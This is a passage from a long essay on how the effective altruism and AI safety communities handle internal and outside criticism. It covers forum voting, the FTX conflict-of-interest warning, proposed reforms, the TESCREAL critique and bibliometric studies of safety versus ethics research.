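Cremer argued that admiration for intelligence keeps junior members quiet. The anonymous authors added that members treat intelligence as a single quantity and assume the leaders have the most of it. Halstead replied that psychologists have good evidence for a general factor in intelligence, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He may be right, but high general ability doesn't make someone an expert on epidemics or banking.

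The movement's treatment of Bankman-Fried supports this argument. The careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed him for three and a half hours, and members asked for his views on everything from AI safety to theories of history, although his only distinction was having apparently made a fortune in cryptocurrency. Leaders don't always want this kind of trust. *Doing EA Better* notes that followers often held the movement's ideas more rigidly than the people who came up with them, and that blog posts based on 30 hours of research or less became standard reading, though their writers hadn't intended this. It also mentions a young member trained in disaster risk who had repeatedly been told to leave that field and work on AI alignment.

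Status also affects what people see on the EA Forum. Users earn points, called karma, when others vote for what they write, and the votes of users with more karma count for more. When the essay appeared, some users had 10 or 16 times the voting power of others. The forum hides comments whose score falls low enough. A comment at −5 after 15 votes could have 13 people voting for it with one point each and two senior users voting against it with nine points each. Few people would then read the comment, and a new user who did might suppose that ten people had voted against it and five for it.

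Weighted voting could equally protect critics. It makes it harder for a crowd of new accounts to bury a post, and long-standing members may be better at recognising a good argument. Showing that it filters out deep criticism would require comparing how members with more and less voting weight vote on the same posts. The scores of posts that link to *Doing EA Better* are mixed. One arguing that the movement's university groups needed fixing has 381 points, while one calling the movement's governance "still a non-issue" has −19. The critical post scored far higher than the reassuring one, though both may have earned their scores for other reasons. The forum had already separated votes on whether a comment is useful from votes on whether people agree with it, which *Doing EA Better* praised as a real improvement.

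### Labels and secrets

"Poor epistemics" is the movement's phrase for bad habits of reasoning. *Doing EA Better* complained that members often used it, along with "poorly argued" and "likely net-negative", in place of an argument. The charge is quick to make, but a critic may need a page to rebut it. It also shifts attention from the claim to the critic, whose next claim is then easier to discount. Members could also treat objections from outsiders as "bad optics", a public relations problem.

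The authors said that they and other critics had learned to add constant reassurances, or to feign ignorance and ask leading questions so that readers would arrive at the criticism themselves. This takes time, and readers can easily miss a criticism that its author never quite states.

The essay accepted that phrases such as "bad epistemics" are sometimes accurate, and some critiques are badly reasoned. It matters whether the person using the label identifies the error. One reader who disagreed with much of the essay still said that opponents of left-wing critiques should answer them with reasons rather than dismiss them as bad epistemics. Nobody seems to have measured how often people use the label without giving a reason, or whether they apply it less often to equally weak arguments for the majority view.

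Secrecy can protect a claim from even a patient and polite critic. Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as how to make a virus more contagious. If a researcher says the best reason for funding a project is too dangerous to publish, outsiders can't check it. The insiders who can check it have usually been chosen because someone trusts them, and in this community that trust may depend partly on their agreeing with the claim. A critic who is told "you would change your mind if you knew the details" can't respond without seeing those details. Showing them in confidence to a qualified sceptic would reduce the problem.

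This worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence that people in the community have used information hazards to deflect criticism. *Doing EA Better* discusses more ordinary secrecy, such as unpublished minutes of grant meetings and unexplained rejections from conferences. Releasing this information wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so withholding it needs another justification, such as protecting applicants' privacy or keeping discussion candid.

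### A warning about crypto money

On 31 August 2022, about ten weeks before FTX collapsed, a writer using the name Sven Rone published *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* as an entry in a contest that paid for criticism of effective altruism. *Doing EA Better* treats the entry as a leading example of a deep critique that the movement failed to heed.

Rone argued that cryptocurrency is a political project to replace existing monetary institutions, so people should debate whether it is good for the world. But the movement gained money and prestige as Bankman-Fried got richer, which gave its members a reason not to start that debate. 80,000 Hours had presented him as someone to admire and mentioned his donations, but never described them as a possible source of bias. Rone warned that a legal or ethical scandal around him would inevitably hurt the whole movement.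 Rone wanted its organisations to disclose such conflicts of interest and then build safeguards against them, whether or not the money had yet changed anyone's opinion.

Rone's essay won no prize, though one of the contest's panellists singled it out for highlighting an important risk. It had appeared outside the EA Forum, so many members may never have come across it. *Doing EA Better* reports that a comment giving well-supported reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried received so many downvotes that the commenter eventually deleted it.

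Rone was right about how exposed the movement was but did not predict fraud. A disclosure at the start of an interview would not have revealed that customers' money was missing, which FTX's professional investors also missed. Disclosure might have made awkward questions seem more normal, and advance planning might have left fewer organisations without money in November. The episode is a better example of people failing to act on a warning than of money silencing someone. Rone had no connection with the movement and no grant from it to lose, and wrote under a pseudonym to protect their reputation.

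In Vox in January 2023, Cremer blamed the disaster on the movement's habit of trusting individuals with good intentions, not on longtermism or utilitarianism. She argued that only institutions can reliably restrain people who take risks with other people's money. She used "epistemic risk" to mean the danger of harm that people could have avoided by knowing more. By her account, people who prided themselves on thinking about unlikely disasters had tied themselves to a gambler, even though allegations about him were easy to find.

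She also wrote that the same donors had paid for academic institutes, think tanks and journalism. Those professions usually keep some distance from each other so that one can catch another's mistakes, and a shared funder makes that harder. Her own article illustrated the point, since it disclosed that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had given a grant to Vox's Future Perfect section.

The economist Tyler Cowen went further and argued that people who had failed to foresee that their own foundation would end deserved less trust when they predicted human extinction. *Doing EA Better* quotes him with approval. Halstead thought this was a play on the words "existential risk", because studying threats to humanity and checking a donor's accounts are different jobs. He is right that the FTX case shows little about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but it does show something about how the movement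 treated warnings that were inconvenient for its donors, which was Rone's subject.

A similar conflict has since developed around AI. The anonymous authors had said the movement's priorities fit "suspiciously well" with the interests of technology billionaires. Halstead replied that hardly any billionaires had been persuaded, and that many effective altruists wanted to slow AI down, which would hurt its investors. That was a good reply in 2023. But *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes a newer loop in which effective altruists joined AI companies, became rich and now fund organisations, including the ones that oversee those companies. An evaluator can take such money and remain honest, but anyone who thinks Rone had a point about cryptocurrency should want to know which evaluators depend on donors who own shares in the companies they evaluate.

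### What readers said in reply

One reader asked the anonymous authors to name one high-quality, deep critique that the movement had not considered properly. The answers included Rone's entry, and the authors suggested *Democratising Risk* and their own essay. A reader of *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* gave a more technical example. Someone well qualified in machine learning had posted a short series questioning "deceptive alignment", the idea that an AI system might pretend to share its makers' goals during training. By this reader's count, each post drew at most one or two thoughtful comments, while a great many people were predicting doom elsewhere on LessWrong. If that is typical, being ignored may be a bigger problem for critics than hostility.

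Halstead gave two counterexamples. He and a co-author had argued that effective altruists had spent most of their money far from optimally, which counts as deep criticism by the essay's definition, and he said people had rewarded him because they found the arguments good. He also cited a well-received post, by writers he had never heard of, that used interest rates to challenge the movement's AI forecasts. The anonymous authors replied that Halstead was an established insider, and conceded that their definition should have included the critic's seniority. That change makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because any successful criticism can now be attributed to the critic's status. The interest-rate post is therefore the better counterexample, since its writers' status is less likely to explain its reception.

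Several readers thought the essay's real aim was to make the movement more left-wing. Halstead pointed out that its authors wanted diversity along nearly every dimension but did not seem to want more Trump supporters or religious fundamentalists. He expected their reforms to turn effective altruism into ordinary left-wing environmentalism. The authors rejected the label and admitted that "essentially all dimensions" was an overstatement.

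The readers had some reason to be suspicious, because the essay lists "Not critical of capitalism" among the marks of a shallow critique and recommends that members engage with "critiques of capitalist modernity". But a conservative donor could support publishing conflicts of interest or protecting whistleblowers, so the political objection applies to only part of the essay. Another reader doubted that any movement would enthusiastically fund people who call it morally corrupt. That is a fair limit on the duty to fund criticism, but a movement can still answer critics it doesn't fund.

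Others thought effective altruists handled criticism well compared with everyone else. One who knew both academia and the charity world had found people there "far pricklier far faster". The anonymous authors had said that most intellectual communities probably prefer shallow criticism to deep, but they thought the problem was unusually large among effective altruists. Both sides offered only personal experience. Even if the comparison is right, prickliness does less damage where critics can seek funding elsewhere. An academic who offends one grant committee can often apply to another, but in 2025 one funder supplied most of the money for AI safety research.

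### What became of the reforms

Cremer had drawn up a list of remedies after funders said they wanted to support criticism, and she raised similar ideas in her meeting with MacAskill. She divided the list, *EA Structural Reforms*, into changes she was fairly sure about and ideas that needed more research. The first group included whistleblower protection, disclosure of conflicts of interest and less dependence on the movement's own funders. She also wanted conferences to hold debates instead of friendly on-stage chats with leaders, and to invite academics who disagreed with the movement to give central talks. The less certain ideas included a "counter foundation" that would pay for investigative reporting on effective altruism and other philanthropy.

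Her most ambitious proposal was to make funding decisions collectively within five years. The movement would start with small pots of money in a safe area and try different methods, each with public argument followed by a vote. Subject experts would always take part, and random samples of members would review the decisions of an existing committee. *Doing EA Better* adopted much of this list and added deadlines and tougher measures, including elected leaders, equal votes on the forum, some grants by lottery and the break-up of the largest funders.

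Halstead saw an obvious problem with voting on grants. If members controlled about $10 billion, many people would suddenly want to join, and he expected spending on pandemics, AI and farm animals to fall close to zero. The authors answered that membership could require a costly commitment, such as years of donations. The small experiments Cremer proposed would have tested both predictions cheaply, but according to *Doing EA Better*, the movement's leaders had rejected even those with little explanation.

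The main official response came from Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Ozzie Gooen of a small research institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. They interviewed about 20 people in six countries and reviewed nearly everything posted on the forum about reform over the previous year. *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) reported that few ideas looked like "clear wins", because usually some thoughtful people thought a proposal was promising and others thought it was harmful. The project took about two person-months. The three regretted first calling it a "taskforce", which made it sound more official than it was. One forum user had doubted that a review so close to the Centre's existing staff could be impartial.

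| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Disclose conflicts of interest in grantmaking | Partly taken up: Wise and colleagues produced material on policies for grantmakers |
| Protect whistleblowers with legal, financial and social support | Partly taken up: the same project produced a guide to raising concerns |
| Investigate the movement's ties to FTX in full | Wise and colleagues wanted this, but in November 2023 knew of nobody doing it |
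| Let members share in funding decisions | Leaders refused small trials, according to *Doing EA Better* |
| Elect leaders | Not adopted; forum users were still debating it in April 2025 |
| Give forum users equal votes | No sign that the forum adopted it |
| Break up the largest funders by early 2026 | Not done; Coefficient Giving increased its giving by more than 50% in 2025 |

Wise and colleagues also published a list of the projects they had considered and left most of them for others to take on. They thought a wider range of funders would clearly help but would be hard to bring about. Three years later the range is widening, largely because people with ties to the movement became rich working at AI companies.

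## Critics from AI ethics and the social sciences

Cremer and Kemp had worked in the community they wrote about, but other critics have observed it from outside, mostly from the social sciences and AI ethics. AI ethics studies the harm AI systems do to people and societies now. A researcher in the field might ask why a hiring program marks down women, who labelled its training data and for what wage, and whom a rejected applicant can appeal to. The computer scientists Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

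Many ethics researchers think the fear of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is hurting today. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It is convincing only if an AI catastrophe is unlikely, which many people who study existential risk deny. So the critics also need to explain why so many intelligent people are worried, and they usually point to the community's history, its institutions and the researchers it leaves out.

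### The TESCREAL thesis

The best-known explanation comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, the former member who wrote an early draft with Kemp. They coined the word "TESCREAL" while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for an online magazine, as its publisher explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. The letters stand for seven movements, which overlap heavily with what Cremer and Kemp had called the techno-utopian approach. Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

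| Movement | Main idea | People associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to improve human bodies and minds, eventually beyond the human | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | An early, largely libertarian form of transhumanism that wanted growth without limits | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving machines will soon transform the world, and people should help this happen safely | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
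| Cosmism (its modern form) | Humans will merge with machines and spread through space | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Find the most effective ways of doing good, and carry them out | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, William MacAskill |

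Eugenics was the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In the twentieth century it led American states to sterilise tens of thousands of people. Gebru and Torres connect transhumanism to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and later became president of the British Eugenics Society. They see modern transhumanism as part of a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals and parents choose enhancements and the state no longer decides who may have children.

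The seven movements share members, ideas and donors, and people from them founded or funded several of the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres conclude that much of the motive for building AGI comes from the eugenic tradition. They also say that that tradition's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI", and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

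Some of this is well documented. Thiel gave money to both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures among them, the worry that less intellectually gifted people might have more children, though he expected other developments to make the issue irrelevant long before it mattered. LessWrong still hosts posts about "techno-eugenics", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, though as an open forum it hosts a wide range of posts.

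The step from intellectual ancestry to present attitudes is much weaker. Opponents of the thesis call this guilt by association. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who invented much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, yet people still use their methods. Gebru and Torres can answer that they are describing attitudes people hold now. That is fair, but it makes Huxley nearly irrelevant, and they would need evidence about the people building AGI, for example on whether they hold worse views about race or disability than other engineers do.

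The acronym also groups people who disagree. Effective altruism began with global poverty, and Yudkowsky wants to stop the work that accelerationists want to speed up. Torres replies, in an article that DAIR quotes, that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". This may be roughly true of the distant future, but governments have to decide whether companies may build superintelligence in the next few years, and the two groups disagree about that. Globaia, which offers a simplified guide to the paper, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes everything in them, and that many people working on AI don't know about the connection. This caveat makes the thesis more accurate, but it also means we can infer very little from it about what any particular researcher thinks.

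The seven movements may not be needed to explain why companies want AGI. Researchers met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to work on machines that could simulate every aspect of intelligence, decades before most of these movements existed. Profit, rivalry and scientific curiosity seem enough to motivate most companies. The thesis does better at explaining why particular people got money early and why a movement focused on AI safety developed so close to the AI industry.

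Apart from their historical argument, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test whether "AGI" is safe because, unlike a program that reads X-rays, it has no defined job, according to the abstract as quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Yudkowsky, whose rationalist movement is the R in TESCREAL, reaches a similar conclusion from very different premises, since he believes nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods. Companies do run useful tests of general systems for particular dangers, such as whether a model will explain how to make a chemical weapon, but these cover only the dangers somebody has thought of.

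### The institutions newcomers pass through

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton took a less accusatory approach and asked how the field spreads its ideas and sustains itself. They began in spring 2022 by reading the founding texts on existential risk and identifying the research, fellowships and community projects that the field's funders supported. Then they documented what the money had produced. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes the work, which later appeared in *First Monday*.

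They examined four sites, including online community-building, through web forums and career advice, and forecasting. A student who has read *Superintelligence* may find the forums while looking for other readers, and then find a job through 80,000 Hours. In forecasting, people predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a test. When models beat the forecasts, some people in the field take it as a reason to spend more on safety. That inference is sensible if they also worry less when models fall short, but Ahmed doesn't discuss whether they do.

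The other two sites were safety research itself and prize competitions. Some competitions offered up to $1 million in total, and more and more took place at academic computer science conferences. A student could therefore encounter the field's questions at an ordinary conference, with prize money for working on them, before hearing about longtermism.

Ahmed and colleagues called the result an "epistemic culture", the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's term for the practices a group uses to produce and pass on knowledge. Ahmed noticed that a growing number of people entering AI safety had no connection with effective altruism, longtermism or the study of existential risk. They still had to pass through institutions shaped by people with those ideas.

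In a hypothetical case, a programmer wants to stop medical chatbots from inventing drug doses, and the fellowship she can get has mentors who work on deceptive AI. They recommend essays on LessWrong, and when she applies for a grant, she has to explain on the form how her project reduces catastrophic risk. Nobody requires her to believe anything, but she learns to describe her work in those terms, and after three years she may find it hard to describe it any other way.

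This is a plausible kind of conformity pressure, and a funder's promise not to punish critics would not remove it. But Ahmed and colleagues studied what the institutions offer. To show that newcomers change their minds, researchers would have to ask them what they believed before and after joining. Many students graduate from religious universities without being religious. Ahmed raised the possibility of an "epistemic monoculture", in which one set of ideas crowds out the rest, only as a question. According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, the team was also studying the day-to-day work of alignment researchers, which might help to answer it.

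Ahmed described the community's fears less carefully. She wrote that the idea of safety behind the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit looked to "a future hundreds of years from now", but many safety researchers expect the danger within a decade or so. Readers who relied on her description would think the feared danger much more distant than those researchers do, and would find the distraction argument more convincing than they should.

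### Distance from the universities

In 2025, Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that so much safety research happens outside academia partly because academics didn't want it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Federal funding agencies also showed little interest. So safety researchers found their own donors, started their own training programmes and published on their own forums.

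This had advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also poor, since overworked reviewers increasingly leave it to ChatGPT. Researchers who post on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum can quickly get detailed, good-faith comments, and anyone can read their work for free.

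Nonprofits funded by worried donors also have the advantage of independence from AI companies, so they can publish bad news that a company might hold back. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers before release and mostly commented on how they would look. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. But the nonprofits' donors have opinions too, and many of the nonprofits' staff used to work at the AI companies or at the funders.

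The harm is easiest to see in particular research topics. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of an AI model do, became very popular among young safety researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this interest "misguided" and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers connected with them. Researchers in natural language processing complained that the newcomers ignored the main academic venues and kept rediscovering existing methods, which would mean that some donors funded duplicate work.

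Transformer also quotes a team of researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its makers, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. The ape researchers wanted apes to have language and read too much into their signs. The team pointed out that the scheming papers came mostly from a small, overlapping group of authors in one tight-knit community, who might be similarly inclined to see what they feared. The team still took the risk seriously and asked for more rigorous experiments.

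The AI Alignment Forum's membership rules formalize some of this separation. To join, a researcher needs "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. They suggest earning that trust by posting a lot of excellent work on LessWrong. This keeps out cranks, but a professor who has studied the subject for ten years may also have to start by proving themselves to LessWrong readers who don't know them.

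Safety researchers outside academia gave Krueger three reasons for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: they were too busy, they didn't know how to write that sort of paper, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Money or training could fix the first two problems. The third should worry the field more, because people who have never talked to outsiders can't know which ones are worth talking to.

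The disadvantages are also political. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a technical community that warned about AI before it had built a coalition with broad appeal.

The original exclusion of safety researchers may now be ending, since safety has become a popular subject in computer science departments. If they return to ordinary conferences as these become more welcoming, rejection by academics probably explains much of the distance between the two groups. Otherwise, habit and preference probably do. Transformer published all of this while receiving most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which counts slightly in the community's favour.

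### Counting papers and co-authors

Two bibliometric studies, which look for patterns in large numbers of publications, have tried to measure how far apart safety and ethics researchers are. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper "pure safety" if all its keywords came from the safety list, "pure ethics" if all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, and examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

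In 83.1% of collaborations, the co-authors had the same label. Roytburg and Miller present this as the starkest evidence of a schism, but the labeling method produces some of it. If a safety author and an ethics author write a paper whose keywords all come from the safety list, the ethics author now has a safety paper and becomes "mixed". If the keywords come from both lists, both authors become mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can therefore never appear as co-authors in this data, however often researchers from the two fields work together.

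Of the 4,564 authors, 51% are mixed. Among pure safety authors, 73.5% of collaborations are with other pure safety authors, and the equivalent for pure ethics authors is 68.2%. The overall figure can be higher than both only if it also counts collaborations between mixed authors, who are hardly evidence of insularity.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* has a better measure, which is the number of steps it takes to get from one author to another through shared co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. This gap is fairly modest. Among pairs of *ethics* authors, 15% are connected within five steps, so an ethics author can on average reach a slightly larger share of safety authors than of other ethics authors.

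Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random lowers the figure only to 52.9%, so nearly any two groups in this network would depend on the same few people to connect them.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh compared the topics of 3,550 AI ethics and AI safety papers published up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and found another 1,397 through a list of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract and sorted the papers by the risks they discussed and the remedies they proposed.

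They found that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing or judging it, while safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of AI models, which the ethics papers didn't cover. But both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how to find out what people value, why benchmarks mislead and what to do about weak regulation. Researchers in the two fields often want the same thing for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want an explanation so that someone refused a loan can challenge the decision, while a safety researcher wants one to catch a dangerous system before it acts.

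Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to measure how similar the safety and ethics papers were in meaning. They found that the two sets grew more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. This suggests that the safety community is not closed to outside ideas, though they warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same.

Neither study counted citations between the fields, so we can't tell from them whether safety researchers learned from ethics researchers or arrived at the same topics independently. Both also left out blog posts, including those on LessWrong, where much of the existential-risk community argues. And both count a paper on "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its rules) as safety research even if its authors have never heard of longtermism. The studies therefore describe two research fields,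 and the community this debate is about makes up only part of one of them.

Even a perfect measure of separation would leave its cause open. Cardiologists rarely write papers with dermatologists, and nobody suspects conformity pressure.

### Dismissal in both directions

Each side has at times treated the other as not worth answering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the fields can deal with each other: attack each other, ignore each other, share a conference while talking past each other, or work on common problems while arguing openly about the rest. They prefer the last. As examples of attacks, they mention critics who accuse the founders of AI safety of bad intentions, and people who dismiss ethics research as non-technical or irrelevant to humanity's long-term future.

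A narrow definition of AI safety can also sideline ethics research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) suggest in *What Is AI Safety?* that the term should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and they expect many safety researchers would agree if asked. But people in the field often reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes caused by future systems and treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Critics who do this work are then seen as outside the field, without anyone having refuted their arguments. This affects who gets grants, whom new researchers read and whom governments invite as experts.

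A safety researcher could reasonably reply that every field has to specialise, and that a donor who fears extinction is entitled to fund work on preventing it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose judging each project by how much harm it prevents. Effective altruists say they already do something close to this, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how likely the catastrophes are.

Critics on the ethics side tend to dismiss opponents by questioning their motives. In their summary of the TESCREAL paper, Gebru and Torres write that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety "to evade accountability". This may describe some company executives well, but it is insulting to a researcher who turned down a much larger salary because she thinks AI might kill her children. She can't refute it with evidence about AI, because it is a claim about her motives. The suspicion that Saphra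 described among academics is similar, because people who have classed a belief as a religion no longer feel they need to check whether it's true.

Some safety researchers have replied that outsiders imagine far more agreement than exists. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the community should do. Many held the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems whose goals differ from ours. But the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might think. The sample was small and included only people who had stayed in the field, but the findings are still a useful caution for critics who know the community mainly through its most famous books.

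According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the hostility drives away newcomers and crowds out people with mixed or uncertain views. They don't measure this, but it seems likely. A young researcher who worries about both biased hiring programs and extinction can expect one group to consider her naive and the other sinister.

### Three researchers who felt like outsiders

Some ethics researchers see the pressure in computer science as a whole. *First Monday* published the TESCREAL paper and the study by Ahmed and colleagues in the same special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, wrote that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seemed to limit what people could publish in mainstream computer science.

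Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, describe what such limits feel like to someone starting a career. The three are graduate students at Cornell and Stanford who trained in computer science and study AI critically. They used autoethnography, in which researchers analyse their own experiences. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of conversation about their time in AI research and wrote detailed notes. They each looked for themes in the notes separately, then agreed on a common set and wrote three short accounts in a shared voice.

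In one account, students in an introductory data science course had to predict insurance risk from medical records, after deleting people whose data were too unusual. Three students realised that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. The assignment included a discussion question about who might be missing and how this could affect them, but the next step used the reduced data anyway. A computer program marked the work, so the three had nobody to argue with. They assumed that their discomfort came from inexperience, and they had other deadlines.

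In another, they had just begun graduate school when they read that armies were using computer vision, and that academic research on it was feeding into surveillance. They asked senior colleagues whether their own research might contribute to this. The colleagues were kind, and encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the same tools. Some also warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in a lab, because others would overlook their technical skills. They came away feeling that their questions were not really permissible, though nobody had told them to be quiet.

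Raman and colleagues explain these experiences through abstraction, the programmer's habit of leaving out details to make a problem manageable. They think research groups treat people in a similar way. A group can discount someone's testimony because she seems naive or not technical enough. It can lose sight of a project's purpose and chase a score, or forget that a system affects some people much more than others. Researchers can also learn to ignore their own unease, which makes the rest easier to bear. Narrow ideas about who counts as a real AI researcher and constant busyness keep this going.

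The paper concerns computational AI research in general, and none of its three accounts is about the existential-risk community, so it can't show that this community excludes anyone. Three personal accounts can show how exclusion works but not how common it is, and Raman and colleagues say they aren't offering a general theory. They also removed details that could identify anyone, which protects their colleagues but means that nobody can ask those colleagues what they remember. The mechanism is still worth looking for elsewhere, because it doesn't depend on ill will. A well-meaning mentor who warns a student about her career can discourage a line of research as effectively as a hostile one. Friendly readers similarly warned Cremer and Kemp about their funding.

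The third account describes a discussion of the TESCREAL paper that one of the three hosted for a group based at Stanford's school of education, with people from computer science, sociology and several other fields. People spoke slowly, explained their terms and felt free to question the paper's assumptions. The three had rarely felt so at ease among computer scientists, and the idea for their own paper came out of their conversation on the walk back to work. A young effective altruist might describe a first LessWrong meetup in much the same way, as the place where people finally took the questions that mattered seriously. The people at both gatherings had chosen to come, so their ease is very weak evidence of how either group would treat someone who thought a paper the group favoured was wrong.

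## The defence: selection, argument and paid criticism

Most members of the community would admit that they agree with one another more than a random group of educated people would, but they deny that anyone made them agree.

### People who agreed before they came

Members say they agree about AI risk because people who already held that view chose to join. Similarly, nearly everyone who works at a malaria charity thinks malaria deserves more money, but few people would suspect the charity of enforcing this, because those who disagree rarely apply. The arguments about AI risk are free to read online, so people can make up their minds long before they meet a member, and those who aren't convinced don't join.

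For a long time, joining the community was also a poor way to fit in. David Krueger recalled that most machine learning academics used to dismiss alignment as fringe. A doctoral student who said in 2012 that AI might kill everyone could expect some colleagues to laugh. Such people were dissenters in their own field, so a wish to conform seems unlikely to have given them the idea.

But someone can defy one group and conform to another. A researcher whose colleagues find her embarrassing may depend more on the few people who take her worry seriously, and may be slow to disagree with them. The argument also fits early members better than recent ones, because so much money now goes to AI safety that a student who voices fears of catastrophe can hope for a fellowship.

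Selection has its own dangers. In a comment under Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the philosopher David Thorstad wrote that many social scientists think like-minded groups tend towards groupthink and extreme views when they deliberate, especially if their members selected themselves and talk mostly online. If he is right, a community could reason badly even without pressure to agree.

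The selection argument still stands even if critics are right that there is some pressure, because we can't infer the amount of pressure from the level of agreement alone. Selection explains less about beliefs that people adopt after they join. Someone who joined because of an interest in malaria nets and three years later expects an AI catastrophe may have been persuaded by a good argument, or may have been influenced by what everyone else thought.

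### May a funder prefer people who agree?

Some members answer complaints about funding by pointing out that the money belongs to the donors. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* makes this point about Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors. It also argues that organisations would probably fail if they tried to pressure the couple by jointly refusing grants, because tens or even hundreds of people would have to risk their livelihoods.

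Ownership settles who may decide. Whether the decisions are good for research is a separate question, and members argued about it at length under Cremer and Kemp's announcement of *Democratising Risk*. A user called Rubi, who thought the paper poorly argued, wrote that a field has terrible habits of reasoning if people lose funding for criticising its dominant view. Losing funding for criticising it *badly* was another matter. Rubi even thought funders had a duty to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. (Rubi later added that the paper was well within acceptable limits and should not cost anyone a grant.)

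Another user, Guy, replied that funding should not depend on agreement with the funder's views at all. Someone else found this very strange, arguing that a Christian foundation can surely require agreement with the Bible, and an animal rights foundation can prefer applicants who care about animals.

Guy accepted that this would be legal and moral, but doubted that the research would be as good at finding the truth. He imagined a foundation whose only condition is that researchers believe animals deserve moral consideration, with staff judging compliance as they go along. Over time, the staff might start testing whether researchers share their opinion about the best way to help animals, and it would be hard for anyone to tell. Another user suggested a compromise in which the funder chooses the topic but judges the work on its rigour, not its conclusions.

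That is sensible, but a funder can fail at it without being dishonest. Suppose half of all papers are sound and the rest are flawed. Sound papers reach the right conclusion 90% of the time and flawed ones 50%. A grantmaker who is 95% sure that advanced AI is dangerous sees a paper concluding that it isn't. By the rules of probability, she should give that paper a 22% chance of being sound before she has read past the abstract. A paper with the opposite conclusion would start at 63%. If she had been undecided about AI, both would start at 50%. Her suspicion is reasonable if she is right about AI, but it makes her less likely to discover her mistake if she is wrong.

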